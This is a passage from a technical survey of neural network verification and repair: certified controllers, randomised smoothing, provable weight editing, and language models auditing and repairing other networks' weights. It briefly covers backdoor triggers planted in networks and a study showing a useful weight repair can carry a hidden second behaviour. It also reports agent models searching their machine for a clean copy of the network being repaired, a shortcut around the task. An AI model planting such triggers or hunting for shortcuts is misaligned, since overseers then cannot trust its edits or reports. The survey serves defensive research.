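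Researchers use such loops mostly for *controllers*, models that repeatedly read the state of a machine and choose an action. They often train a second network alongside the controller as a *certificate*. A common type is a Lyapunov function V, which acts like a measure of energy. V is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else, and it must fall at every step. If V falls throughout a region that the machine can't leave, the machine will settle at the target from any starting point in that region, which engineers call the *region of attraction*.

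A machine whose state is one number x can illustrate the loop. Without control, x grows by 20 percent per step. The controller applies a push u = −k·x, which makes the next state 1.2·x + u. The certificate is V = x². If training begins with k = 0.1, the verifier returns the counterexample x = 1, because the next state is 1.1 and V rises from 1 to 1.21. Training on that point might raise k to 0.5. The next state would then be 0.7, and V would fall from 1 to 0.49.

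Now suppose the motor can't push harder than 1 in either direction. The verifier returns x = 6, where the next state is 7.2 − 1 = 6.2. No value of k can fix this, because the motor is already at its limit. The engineers have to shrink the region, and the proof succeeds for every non-zero x strictly between −5 and 5. A counterexample can therefore mean that the controller is wrong or that the specification is impossible to meet, and the loop will run forever if nobody checks for the second case.

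It may also run forever because the verifier is too weak. If V does fall everywhere but the bounds are too loose to prove it, there is neither a counterexample to train on nor a proof. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, 2024) addresses this with CT-BaB, which trains directly on certified bounds instead of counterexamples. The program divides the region into boxes and lowers the worst bound in each. When a box remains difficult, it splits the box and adds the smaller ones to the training set. The final verification can reuse these boxes. Shi reports that the resulting controllers were faster to verify and had larger proved regions of attraction than those from earlier methods.

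Both approaches appear in VNN-COMP 2026. One set of 80 problems comes from a controller trained with Shi's method to fly a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, in two dimensions. The network has only 275 parameters and six inputs. It includes a small ReLU network that approximates the aircraft's motion, so the proof applies only to that approximation.

Another set, cersyve, has a different kind of certificate, which marks some states as safe. The verifier must prove that every state marked safe obeys the machine's constraints, and that the machine never moves from a safe state to an unsafe one. The set has nine control tasks with two to six state variables each, and its proposers supply two versions of each certificate, from before and after fine-tuning. Their full software package includes adversarial training and training guided by a verifier. These specifications cover the entire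 range of states, unlike those for the image problems, so the proof still applies when the machine reaches a state that was not in the training data.

That is possible because the networks are tiny and have few inputs. A region covering all possible photographs would be far too large for any verifier to check.

### Randomised smoothing

*Randomised smoothing* builds a new classifier from an existing one without analysing the network's internals, which is difficult for large networks. To label an image, the new classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the original network on the noisy copy, repeats this many times, and returns the most common label.

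Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the original network gives the winning label to a noisy copy with probability p, where p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's label can't change within a distance of

R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so R is 1.16.

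The formula comes from the most fragile network that fits the known value of p, which divides the space of images with a single flat boundary. If a share p of the noisy copies falls on the winning side, the image must be σ·Φ⁻¹(p) away from the boundary. Moving the image straight towards the boundary by that distance puts half the copies on each side, and only then can the label change. With any other network that has the same p, the image must move at least as far before the label can change.

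In the example network, suppose again that the label is "high" when y is above 1, and let σ = 0.5. Around the input (1, 0), about 86.7 percent of noisy copies get the label "high", so R is about 0.55. The original network's label changes at (0.5, 0), which is only 0.5 away, but the smoothed classifier still returns "high" there because more than half of the noisy copies of that point get that label. The guarantee therefore applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network deployed without the noise.

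The exact value of p is unknown, so the program estimates it from samples and uses a lower limit in the formula. Suppose 990 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label. The estimate is 0.99, but the lower limit at 99.9 percent confidence is about 0.976, which reduces R from 1.16 to 0.99. If all the copies agree, R depends only on how many there are. With σ = 0.5 and the same confidence, R is 0.75 for 100 copies, 1.23 for 1,000, and 1.91 for 100,000.

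The result is a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. At 99.9 percent confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, so a test of 10,000 images could include about ten false ones. Raising the confidence shrinks the radius only slightly. With 100,000 agreeing copies, reducing the chance of error to one in a million lowers the radius from 1.91 to about 1.82.

Because the method needs only the network's outputs, it works on networks too large for bound propagation. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 percent of test images at a radius of 0.5. In 2022, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71 percent by using a pretrained diffusion model to remove most of the noise from each copy before passing it to an ordinary pretrained classifier.

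These percentages can't be compared directly with the certified accuracies in the table above, because the radius is defined differently here, as the Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values). In an image with 150,528 values, changing one value by 0.5 gives a distance of 0.5, and so does changing every value by 0.0013, about a third of 1/255. The guarantee therefore protects better against large changes to a few pixels than against small changes to all of them.

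This method is slow to run. If one run of the network takes a millisecond, a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes 100 seconds, unless the program can process many copies in parallel. Predictions without a certificate require fewer copies, but still many more than one. A model from certified training runs no slower than any other network of its size, because all the extra work happens before deployment.

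Doubling σ would double the radius if p stayed the same. But the added noise hides more of the picture, starting with the details that distinguish similar classes, so p falls and the classifier makes more mistakes.

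## Repairing a trained model by editing its weights

Engineers can't always retrain a model when they find a failure. The training data may be private, deleted or lost, and a full training run can take days or weeks. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, add that retraining can change the model in arbitrary ways and introduce new bugs. In *repair*, engineers start from the trained weights and look for a small change that removes the known failure without affecting the rest of the model's behaviour.

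Suppose a classifier of handwritten digits fails in fog, and engineers repair it using 100 foggy images. They can then measure three things:

- *Efficacy* is the share of those 100 images that the repaired model labels correctly.
- *Generalisation* is the gain in accuracy on other foggy images.
- *Drawdown* is the loss of accuracy on clear images, which the model handled well before.

A table that stores the right label for each of the 100 images would have perfect efficacy and no drawdown, but it would not generalise. Most repair methods therefore edit the weights, and keep the edit small to try to limit drawdown.

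### Repair at the corners

In the example network, y = v1·h1 + v2·h2 with both output weights equal to 1, and the specification "y ≤ 1.5" fails. Because y is linear on each of the square's four triangles, it is largest at one of their corners, so the specification holds everywhere if it holds at those corners. At (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), both hidden units are 0, so y is 0 whatever the output weights are. The other two corners give

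2·v1 ≤ 1.5 at (1, 1)
2·v2 ≤ 1.5 at (1, −1)

Both conditions are linear in the weights, so a linear program can find the smallest change that satisfies them, which gives v1 = v2 = 0.75. Adversarial training reached the same weights after two rounds, but solving the linear program also proves that the specification now holds and that no smaller change to these weights would satisfy it.

The repair multiplies every output by 0.75, including outputs that already met the specification. At (0.5, 0), for example, y falls from 1 to 0.75. Suppose again that the label is "high" when y is above 1, and that all the original labels were correct. The repaired network then mislabels every point where y was between 1 and 1.33, about 12 percent of the square.

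Engineers could try to prevent this by requiring more inputs to keep their labels, such as (0.6, 0), where y was 1.2 and the label was "high". But v1 + v2 would then have to exceed 1.67, which is impossible if neither weight exceeds 0.75. The linear program would have no solution, and the engineers would have to edit a different layer or give up one of the requirements.

### Editing an inner layer

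The last layer is easy to edit because the output is linear in its weights. The weights of earlier layers also determine where units switch on and off, so changing them moves the corners at which the output must be corrected. This makes it NP-hard to repair even one such layer exactly.

Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the problem by running two copies of the network. One copy keeps the original weights and determines only which units are on. The other uses those on-off states with the edited weights to compute the output. Editing the weights then doesn't move the corners, and the output is linear in the edited weights of any one layer.

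The result is no longer an ordinary network, and its output can jump at the edge of a triangle. In the example, one of the smallest repairs of the first layer lowers the weight of x1 in both sums from 1 to 0.5. At (1, 1), the output is 1.5 on the side where only h1 is on. It is 1 on the side where both units are on, because h2 can be negative in the second copy and equals −0.5 here. The repair is still valid because the linear program checks each corner once for every triangle that meets there.

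Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on a digit classifier with 88,010 weights. They drew 100 straight lines, each from a clear image to a foggy version of it, and required the correct label at every point on every line. The network's linear pieces divided these lines into segments with 16,024 endpoints to check. They compared the method with *fine-tuning*, which continues ordinary training on sample points from the lines.

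| Method | Drawdown (points) | Generalisation (points) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provable repair of the second layer | 2.4 | 42.9 | 11 minutes |
| Provable repair of the last layer | 5.9 | 46.0 | 18 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 31.4 | 37.7 | 3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 3.2 | 60.0 | 2 seconds |

With the better of the two learning rates, fine-tuning generalised best and lost less accuracy on clear images than the last-layer repair. With the other rate, the model lost almost a third of its accuracy on those images. Provable repair has no learning rate to choose, and it is the only one of these methods that guarantees the label at every point on each line.

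The guarantee mattered more for the ACAS Xu network in which Reluplex had found a violation. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired it on ten two-dimensional slices of the input space in 21 seconds. The repair broke none of the 5,466 test inputs that the network had handled correctly, and it fixed 94.7 percent of 5,466 violations outside the slices. Fine-tuning fixed slightly more of those violations but broke 650 of the correct inputs. The provable method was limited to slices because the network has five inputs, and listing the linear pieces of a network this size was too slow in more than two dimensions.

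### Keeping the architecture

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) removed this limit and the need for a second copy in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Their tool, APRNN, chooses an on-off pattern for each corner in advance and adds it to the linear program. For example, if h1 should be on at (1, 1), its new sum there must be at least 0. With the pattern fixed, the output is linear in the weights of one layer and the constants of that layer and all later ones. If every corner of a region has the same pattern, the network is linear across the region, so checking the corners is enough. APRNN misses repairs that need a different pattern, but users can try again with another one.

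APRNN took 5 seconds to repair a digit classifier using 100 foggy images. Accuracy rose by 31.5 points on other foggy images and fell by 1.3 points on clear ones. The two-copy method took 187 seconds, and its accuracy rose less on other foggy images and fell more on clear ones.

APRNN also works on much larger networks. In one test, it took 49 minutes to correct the labels that ResNet152, a classifier with 60.2 million weights, gave to 50 photographs. Accuracy on 50,000 standard test images fell by 1.33 points, so correcting 50 mistakes added about 665 others. In another test, it took 32 minutes to correct the labels that VGG19, which has 143.7 million weights, gave to 50 foggy photographs. The repaired network made only about ten more mistakes on the 50,000 test images, and its accuracy on the same foggy photographs with thinner or thicker fog rose by 23 points. The same kind of fog repair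 lowered ResNet152's accuracy on the standard test images by 1.32 points, so drawdown is hard to predict from the failure alone.

Tao and colleagues then repaired the same ACAS Xu network over its entire input space. They divided the space into 27,600 pieces, and in 102 seconds APRNN found weights that provably satisfy all five safety properties that apply to the network. This is a strong result, but a network could also satisfy all five properties by always advising "weak left" and ranking "clear of conflict" second, so engineers would still need to measure how often the repaired network's advice differs from the original's.

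The method works poorly with smooth activation functions. On a digit classifier that used GELU, a function common in language models, a repair with 100 images lowered accuracy by 42 points. The method also scales poorly, because the number of corners doubles with each input that can vary. Making a digit classifier robust to changes in 16 pixels required checking 65,536 corners and took 3.7 hours, while a box in which all 784 pixels can vary has 2^784 corners.

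*Patching* avoids drawdown by leaving the original weights unchanged. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) describes REASSURE, which adds a small network for each faulty linear piece and confines the change to that piece. Tao and colleagues tested it on foggy digits and found no drawdown but also no generalisation. Patching 500 pieces increased one network from 150,210 parameters to 318 million, and the patched network needed a minute to label one image.

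### Editing with bounds instead of corners

Bound propagation can replace the list of corners. The program computes a bound on the output as a formula in the new weights, then looks for the smallest edit that brings the bound within the specification. With CROWN's upper lines, the bound for the example network is

y ≤ v1 + v2 + max(v1, v2)

The smallest edit that brings this down to 1.5 sets v1 = v2 = 0.5, compared with 0.75 when editing at the corners. As in certified training, a loose bound makes the change larger than necessary.

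*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) presents PREPARED, a method of this kind whose tight bounds depend on the new weights. Given a network and a property it violates from the VNN-COMP problem sets, PREPARED takes at most 45 seconds to produce an edited network that provably satisfies the property. Tao and Thakur also used it to make image classifiers and BERT, a language model, locally robust, and to train a model of a geological process to obey physical constraints.

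Other methods adapt provable repair to particular models or requirements:

- Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, guarantee correct labels for a chosen set of images without changing the transformer's architecture.
- *WARP* (2026) edits a layer just before the last one in a language classifier, because a two-class model's last layer may have too few weights to correct many examples. It approximates the effect of a weight change as linear, solves for an edit that fixes the failures and preserves chosen correct answers, and repeats.
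- *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bounds the last layer's inputs over all the cases that should count as similar, then solves for the smallest change to that layer that makes the decisions fair.
- Tao and Thakur (2025), in *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, constrain a network's gradients instead of its outputs. Tao and Thakur tried this on image classifiers and on the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

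### The complexity of repair

Repair at the corners reduces to a linear program only because it edits the weights of one layer and fixes the on-off states. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies the general problem of whether changing at most k weights can make a network meet its specification for every input in a region.

Repair appears harder than verification, because checking a proposed repair means verifying the whole repaired network. Wurm proves that if each new weight must come from a finite list of values, the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class that contains all of NP and is probably larger. If the new weights can be any real numbers, the constraints multiply unknown weights by unknown unit values, and the problem belongs to ∃∀ℝ, a class that allows such products. These results are upper limits on the difficulty. Wurm conjectures, but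 hasn't proved, that repair is as hard as any problem in these classes.

The difference between the two versions matters because many tools search over real numbers and then round the result to the computer's number format. If the example's weights had to be multiples of 0.1, rounding 0.75 up to 0.8 would break the specification again, and the best valid repair would be 0.7. Edits that use very large weights can also fail because of the number format, as Nusrat and Nusrat found when a language model made the edits.

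### Searching for a repair

*Search-based repair* does not prove the repair correct, but it needs only examples of right and wrong behaviour rather than a formal specification. Arachne, a well-known method, first uses gradients to find weights that affect the model's outputs on failing inputs more than on inputs it handles correctly. It then generates many candidate changes to those weights, scores them, and combines the better ones into new candidates. As with adversarial training, fixing the known failures can leave related ones unfixed.

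*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses *Shapley values* to choose what to edit. A unit's Shapley value is its average contribution to the output over every order in which the units could be added. Computing this exactly is too slow for a large network, so the paper's tool, SHARPEN, estimates it in one backward pass. SHARPEN ranks the layers, picks suspicious units in the worst layers, and runs a search that learns which weights should change together.

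Sun and colleagues tested SHARPEN on adversarial images, unfair decisions and *backdoors*, which are hidden triggers that make a model give an attacker's chosen label. On a score combining repair success with retained accuracy, it beat the best earlier methods by up to 5.78 percent for adversarial images, 11.82 percent for unfair decisions and 10.56 percent for backdoors, and accuracy usually fell by less than 2 points. To repair backdoors, however, SHARPEN finds the faulty units by comparing the model with a clean version, and anyone who has a clean version could use that version instead of repairing the model.

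Another approach infers the missing specification from the model itself. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) records which units are on in a chosen layer for many inputs, then trains a decision tree to predict the model's behaviour from that record. Each branch of the tree is a rule. For the example network, one rule might be "if h1 ≤ 0.75 and h2 ≤ 0.75, then y ≤ 1.5", which is true for every input.

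Such rules can be used to repair a model. NNrepair, a related tool, uses a rule for correct behaviour as the target for an inner layer and solves for a small weight change that makes the failing inputs follow the rule.

The rules can be weak. One rule for detecting a digit classifier's mistakes caught only 30 percent of them, though 80 percent of the new images it flagged were misclassified. Prophecy can try to prove a rule with the verifier Marabou. If the proof fails, it shrinks the region the rule covers and tries again. The last attempt covers a single input and always succeeds, so a proved rule may cover only that input.

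### A comparison of 16 methods

Researchers had tested most repair methods on different models and data, and some had used test images for the repair. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) ran 16 methods under the same conditions on five image classifiers, from a small digit-recognition network to DenseNet121, which has 249 layers and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The study repaired the models with one set of images and measured the results on a separate test set. The share of mistakes fixed therefore measures generalisation, not efficacy.

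Six of the methods retrain or fine-tune the whole model, two change or add to particular layers, and eight edit the weights of selected units. The averages below cover only the cases where each method worked.

| What the method changes | Original mistakes fixed | Relative change in accuracy | Test images newly mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Particular layers | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
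| Selected units | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

In the comparison by You et al., methods that change the whole model fixed about twice as many mistakes as the others and were the only group to improve accuracy on average. The layer-level group contained only REASSURE and a search-based method, 3M-DNN. The study did not include APRNN or the two-copy method, so it is not evidence against repair by linear programming.

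Apricot fixed the most mistakes in a single test. It trains 20 models on different parts of the data and moves the faulty model's weights towards those of the models that give the right answer. It fixed over 70 percent of the digit network's mistakes and raised its accuracy by 1.18 percent. But it fixed only 2.6 percent of the mistakes on a larger network and reduced accuracy by more than 10 percent on DenseNet121. It also took 227 hours on one mid-sized classifier, while Arachne took 19 minutes. Most other methods also did worse on larger networks. For example, Arachne fixed 12.7 percent of the mistakes on digits but 0.34 percent on DenseNet121.

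A repair method can fix many of a model's mistakes without improving its overall accuracy. Editable Training fixed 36 percent of the mistakes of a classifier that was wrong on 34 percent of its test images. These fixes corrected about 12.6 percent of all the images, but the repaired model mislabelled about 12.4 percent of all the images that the original had classified correctly, so overall accuracy hardly changed. Users who had learned where the old model was reliable would have to learn this again for the new one.

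Of 63 combinations of method and data set, only 11 fixed more than 5 percent of the mistakes without reducing accuracy, and ten of those changed the whole model. Of the three methods that never reduced accuracy, GenMuNN fixed nothing on four of the five data sets, and VERE ran on only one data set, where it fixed 0.5 percent of the mistakes. The third, FSGMix, fine-tunes the model on extra images based on its failures.

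Repairs also affected properties they were not meant to change. HUDD, which retrains on images similar to typical failures, achieved some of the largest gains in accuracy but made every model easier to attack. On photographs of faces, 3M-DNN increased a measure of unequal treatment across races by 44 percent, while INNER, which edits selected units, reduced it by 34 percent. You et al. found that combining the predictions of the original and repaired models reduced such side effects, but this requires running both models.

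### Proving that an edit removed one skill and kept another

Some edits are meant to remove an ability rather than correct a mistake. A developer may want a language model to lose a dangerous skill but keep its useful ones. Developers usually check such edits by testing, but *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) proves the effect of an edit for every input in a region.

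Suppose the example network has two outputs, A = h1 − 0.1 and B = h2 − 0.1, and a skill is present wherever its output is positive. Setting the weights that feed h1 to zero makes A equal to −0.1 everywhere and doesn't affect B. The edit therefore provably removes skill A over the whole square and preserves skill B wherever it was present. The proof is harder when both skills use the same units.

Uddin and colleagues show that a fixed procedure that tests finitely many inputs can't replace such a proof, even if each test depends on earlier answers. The tested inputs always leave gaps, and three extra ReLUs can produce a narrow spike inside one gap and exactly zero everywhere else, so the skill survives there while every test passes. In one such network, the skill survived in a band 0.0006 wide that a grid of 40,401 test points missed. The argument doesn't cover random tests, which can only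 put a probable upper limit on the size of such a region.

Pockets like this also appeared in ordinary training. Among 160 small networks with four or five inputs, the solver found three in which an edit passed every test but the network still had the skill on some inputs. The pockets filled less than 1.5 millionths of the input space, so they matter mainly if someone is looking for them.

The largest model in the study is a two-layer transformer. CROWN proved that an edit to it removed one skill and preserved another, even if every number in the input vectors changed by up to about 0.008. Replacing a single token moves its vector more than 300 times as far, so the proof provides little evidence about how the edited model handles reworded text.

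An edit can preserve a skill but make it more fragile. In a smaller transformer, the retained skill withstood every change of up to 0.034 before the edit, but only up to 0.0125 afterward. Removal can also be incomplete in another way. In one small network, the edit kept the removed skill's output below its threshold everywhere, but the output still varied with the input it was supposed to ignore.

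Deleting units or individual weights worked much better than *steering*, which adds a constant to the units' sums. Steering affected the retained skill more as the constant grew, and in one transformer no constant removed one skill while preserving the other.

Every skill in these experiments is defined exactly, for example by whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Nobody has a comparably exact definition of an answer that would help someone build a weapon, so a prover would have no precise claim to check.

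## Language models that debug other networks

Every repair method in the previous section, from search to provable repair, follows a procedure that people designed in advance. In *weight-space programming*, a language model reads another network's weights, works out what they compute and edits them without gradient training. It can start from a plain-language description, and it chooses how to look for the fault.

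### The first report

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026) introduced the term on November 2. It describes eight experiments with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, under widely varying conditions. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, lists what the model could use in each. Only three experiments had the model work from the raw numbers of a trained network without being able to write code or run the network. Those networks had between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. In every experiment on a real language model, it could write Python programs to analyse the weights.

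One of the three was a repair. A simulated car had to back up before it could jump over a strip, and its trained controller failed in all 256 attempts. GPT-6 Astra received the controller's 171,664 weights and a recording of one failed attempt. It changed 6,073 of the weights, or 3.5 percent, and the edited controller succeeded in all 1,024 test attempts. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) calls the measurement solid but points out that it covers one task and one edit.

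GPT-6 Astra also named the game that each of four small networks had learned to play. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that this takes less insight than it seems to. Each input represented one grid cell and one labelled kind of object, such as the player. Three lines of Python can measure how strongly the first layer responds to each input and plot the result. For Breakout, the player's weights form a horizontal line at the bottom, where the paddle moves.

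The model did worse with a larger network. Takehi and colleagues gave it two copies of Gemma 3, a language model with 270 million parameters, and asked which copy had learned to agree with its user. The model failed all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it also had the attention patterns for texts it chose, it picked the right copy in all three pairs. Guessing would get all three right one time in eight, so even this result is weak evidence.

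### Bench the Weights

Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026), in *Bench the Weights*, tested debugging on a much larger set of 42 public networks. These have 1 million to 230 million parameters and cover tasks such as language, image classification and speech. A language-model agent planted two or three bugs in each network, changing at most 3 percent of the weights. The bugs move weights, reorder them or flip their signs without deleting any, so an exact repair always exists.

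The agent had to keep redesigning the bugs until they met several conditions. The altered weights had to look like normal trained weights. Workarounds such as refitting a layer had to recover less than half of the lost performance, and undoing only one bug less than 20 percent. The agent also had to show that it could repair the network almost completely with the tools a solver would have.

Two bugs can hide each other like this even in the example network. Suppose the weights that feed h2 have the wrong signs, so that h2 = max(0, x2 − x1), and the output subtracts h2 instead of adding it. The average error over the square is 2/3. Correcting either bug alone leaves it at 2/3, while correcting both brings it to 0. An engineer who tested one edit at a time and kept only those that lowered the error would reject both corrections.

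A solver gets the faulty network, its score and a higher score, described as that of another network with the same architecture. Nobody tells the solver that the weights have changed. It has 25 minutes and 50 forward passes, each of which runs the network on a batch of examples. It can write Python code and edit up to 3 percent of the weights, but it can't compute gradients. Faro and colleagues then measure *recovery* on hidden test data:

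recovery = (repaired score − faulty score) / (original score − faulty score)

If the bugs lower a classifier's accuracy from 71 to 12 percent and the solver raises it to 49 percent, the recovery is 37 of the 59 lost percentage points, or 63 percent. A problem counts as solved when the recovery reaches 75 percent.

GPT-6.2 Astra did best of the 19 models, recovering 80 percent of the lost performance on average and solving 30 or 31 of the 42 problems in each of two rounds. GPT-6.2 Sol, also from OpenAI, came second with an average recovery of 49 percent, and no other model exceeded 38 percent. Progress has been fast. No model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem. GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, solved 12, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out on November 17. No model solved any of the 11 hardest problems.

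Thirteen of the 19 models located the bugs in at least two thirds of their trials, meaning that they either edited an altered part of the network or named an altered layer. This measure is generous because the bugs often affected many layers. When GPT-6.2 Astra named a specific layer, it was correct 85 percent of the time, but picking a layer of the same kind at random would have been correct 60 percent of the time.

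The most common failure was to edit the right weights and then undo the edit. In 85 percent of these cases, the edit had not raised the score. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol kept about half of such edits, while most other models kept a quarter to a third. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both corrected the first of two bugs in a text classifier. GPT-6.2 Astra kept the correction because the repaired layers now resembled the healthy ones, but Claude Fable 5.2 undid it because the score had not changed.

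A rising score on the practice examples could also be misleading. Three of the weaker models, from Qwen, GLM and DeepSeek, often reached 75 percent recovery on those examples but almost never on the hidden ones. Six models searched their machine for a clean copy of the network, but there wasn't one.

Faro and colleagues also gave three models different amounts of time on nine of the problems, with two attempts at each. The average recovery was:

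| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% |

The two-hour runs also allowed 1,000 forward passes instead of 50. But Google's Gemini 4 Neon used a median of 14 passes in its 25-minute runs, so time was probably the tighter limit. The main ranking therefore partly measures speed, and a model that does poorly in 25 minutes may find the same repair with more time.

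### An audit of clinical networks

Nusrat and Nusrat gave a language model no tools. Their networks, most of which have 433 parameters, screen requests for head-and-neck radiotherapy plans. A request that breaks any of the four rules in a written protocol must go to a physicist instead of automated planning. A request breaks one of these rules if its dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.

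The researchers planted the flaws through the training data. For 12 networks, the training requests broke one rule only when they also broke another, so the network could learn to ignore the first. Three others learned a spinal-cord threshold that was wrong by 3 gray (Gy), the unit of radiation dose. The last three learned a hidden trigger that let through requests with a missing anatomical structure if the volume to be treated was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

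Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, received only the protocol and the weights. It named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, and its edits repaired all 16. The median edit changed 3 parameters. Fourteen of the repairs broke no correct decisions among about 420,000 test requests, and the other two broke 2 and 18 correct decisions.

The shifted threshold shows how so small an edit can be enough. The networks measure doses in units of 10 Gy. A unit that computes

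max(0, lowest achievable dose − requested limit − 0.3)

therefore switches on only when the limit is more than 3 Gy too low. Changing the constant from −0.3 to 0 corrects the threshold. Opus 5.5 calculated the switching points of the real units in this way, then adjusted the constants of one to three units in each network.

Other methods found the same flaws:

| Method | Ignored rules and shifted thresholds found | Triggers found | Healthy networks cleared |
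|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 reading the weights | 15 of 15 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Simple statistics of the weights | 15 of 15 | 0 of 3 | – |
| Opus 5.5 choosing up to 150 test requests | 5 of 5 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Comparing 399,528 decisions with the protocol | 15 of 15 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simple statistics flag inputs with unusually small weights and units that switch on too late. Nusrat and Nusrat already knew the types of flaw when they chose these statistics, while Opus 5.5 had to decide what to look for. Still, the flaws were visible in single units, which makes the 15 successes less impressive.

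Testing against the protocol was the best way to detect flaws. It took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks in the main test, while reading one network's weights took minutes to tens of minutes. Fine-tuning on requests labelled by the protocol also repaired every network, in about three seconds each, but changed at least 432 of the 433 parameters. The main advantage of the language model's repairs is that they are small enough for a physicist to read and check.

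Opus 5.5 was least reliable on networks without bugs. It judged two of the five correct without being forced to answer. It called a third correct only after the researchers demanded a final answer, and described that verdict as tentative. It reported a bug that didn't exist in the fourth, and its edit made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. A hospital would need an auditor that reliably recognizes bug-free models, because a department that wants to use a model has to know when nothing is wrong with it.

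Some repairs also used weights as large as 20 million. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed in 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use to run networks quickly. In most of these failures, the network sent every request to automated planning, including those a physicist should have seen.

### Pairing the language model with a verifier

*A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shows that a useful repair to a model's weights can also introduce behaviour nobody requested, so edits need independent checks.

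A verifier could provide much of that check for the clinical networks. All four rules are linear comparisons between inputs, so the protocol translates into six specifications. Four require the network to escalate whenever a particular rule applies. The other two require it not to escalate when no rule applies. There are two of these because one rule has two conditions, and a request can avoid that rule by failing either one. Most of the networks have 32 ReLUs, about a tenth as many as an ACAS Xu network. Nusrat and Nusrat did not try formal verification, but they expect it would most likely do better at this size.

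A complete verifier would also have applied a stricter standard, returning a counterexample for each of the four "healthy" networks, out of five, that made between one and seven mistakes on the test requests. Opus 5.5 had to say whether each network followed the protocol for *every* request, so the literal answer for those four was no.

Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026), in *Spec2Weights*, combine a language model with formal checks, using networks that the model writes from scratch. The process has three steps:

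1. The researchers fix the network's architecture and describe the task in plain language.
2. The language model writes a short Python program that sets every weight, without data or training.
3. A separate program tries to prove that the network gives the right answer for every input in a stated domain, in the 32-bit arithmetic the network will use.

The proofs take advantage of the simple structure of these networks. One network checks the Luhn checksum, which catches typing errors in card numbers. The 10^16 possible 16-digit numbers are far too many to test, but each digit adds between 0 and 9 to the checksum's total, so the total can take only 145 values. The proof therefore has to follow only 145 states of the hidden units, and it takes a tenth of a second.

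Twelve of the first 15 networks passed such a check. One of them, which computes the day of the week, initially got every date wrong by one day because the language model had written a constant as 4 instead of 5. With that constant corrected, the network is provably right for every date from 1600 to 2399. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote one network for each of another 30 tasks, and 25 were provably exact at the first attempt. The other five calculate income tax, and in tests at every whole dollar they were off by at most 11 cents.

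The proofs also show where a network stops working. One network that finds shortest paths is exact for distances up to 4,096 and returns 4,096 for anything longer. The user gets no warning of this unless the surrounding software treats 4,096 as an error.

All of these tasks have exact rules, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code is simpler when a rule is used on its own. A written network is useful where the hardware runs only networks, or as part of a larger model. The proofs take little compute because the weights are mostly small integers or short binary fractions. Trained weights are rarely this simple, so a language model's edit to a trained network would usually need a general verifier, such as α,β-CROWN or the largely model-written Vibecheck.

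### Planted and natural bugs

Researchers plant bugs so that they know the right answer and can tell whether a solver found the fault or only raised the score. But planted bugs differ from bugs that arise in training. In Bench the Weights, the original network still exists, and the solver can restore it by changing at most 3 percent of the weights. The undamaged layers also give clues about what the damaged ones should look like. A network that learned the wrong thing may have no small repair, and nobody has a correct version to compare it with.

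The planted bugs may be harder than natural ones in one respect, because the agent designed them so that fixing only one brings almost no improvement. Natural bugs don't necessarily mask each other so well. Faro and colleagues also acknowledge that all their bugs belong to one structural family, and that the agent may favour some kinds over others. A recovery of 80 percent therefore doesn't predict how much of a natural failure GPT-6.2 Astra could repair.

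The clinical flaws are closer to natural ones because the networks learned them from misleading data, much as the chest X-ray classifiers learned to recognise hospitals. Four pilot networks had both a planted flaw and one that nobody had planned, which let through 24 to 28 percent of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure. Opus 5.5 found and repaired the planted flaw in all four networks but did not report the unplanned one in any of them. It may have stopped looking after finding one fault, but an engineer who relied on the audit would still have deployed a faulty network.

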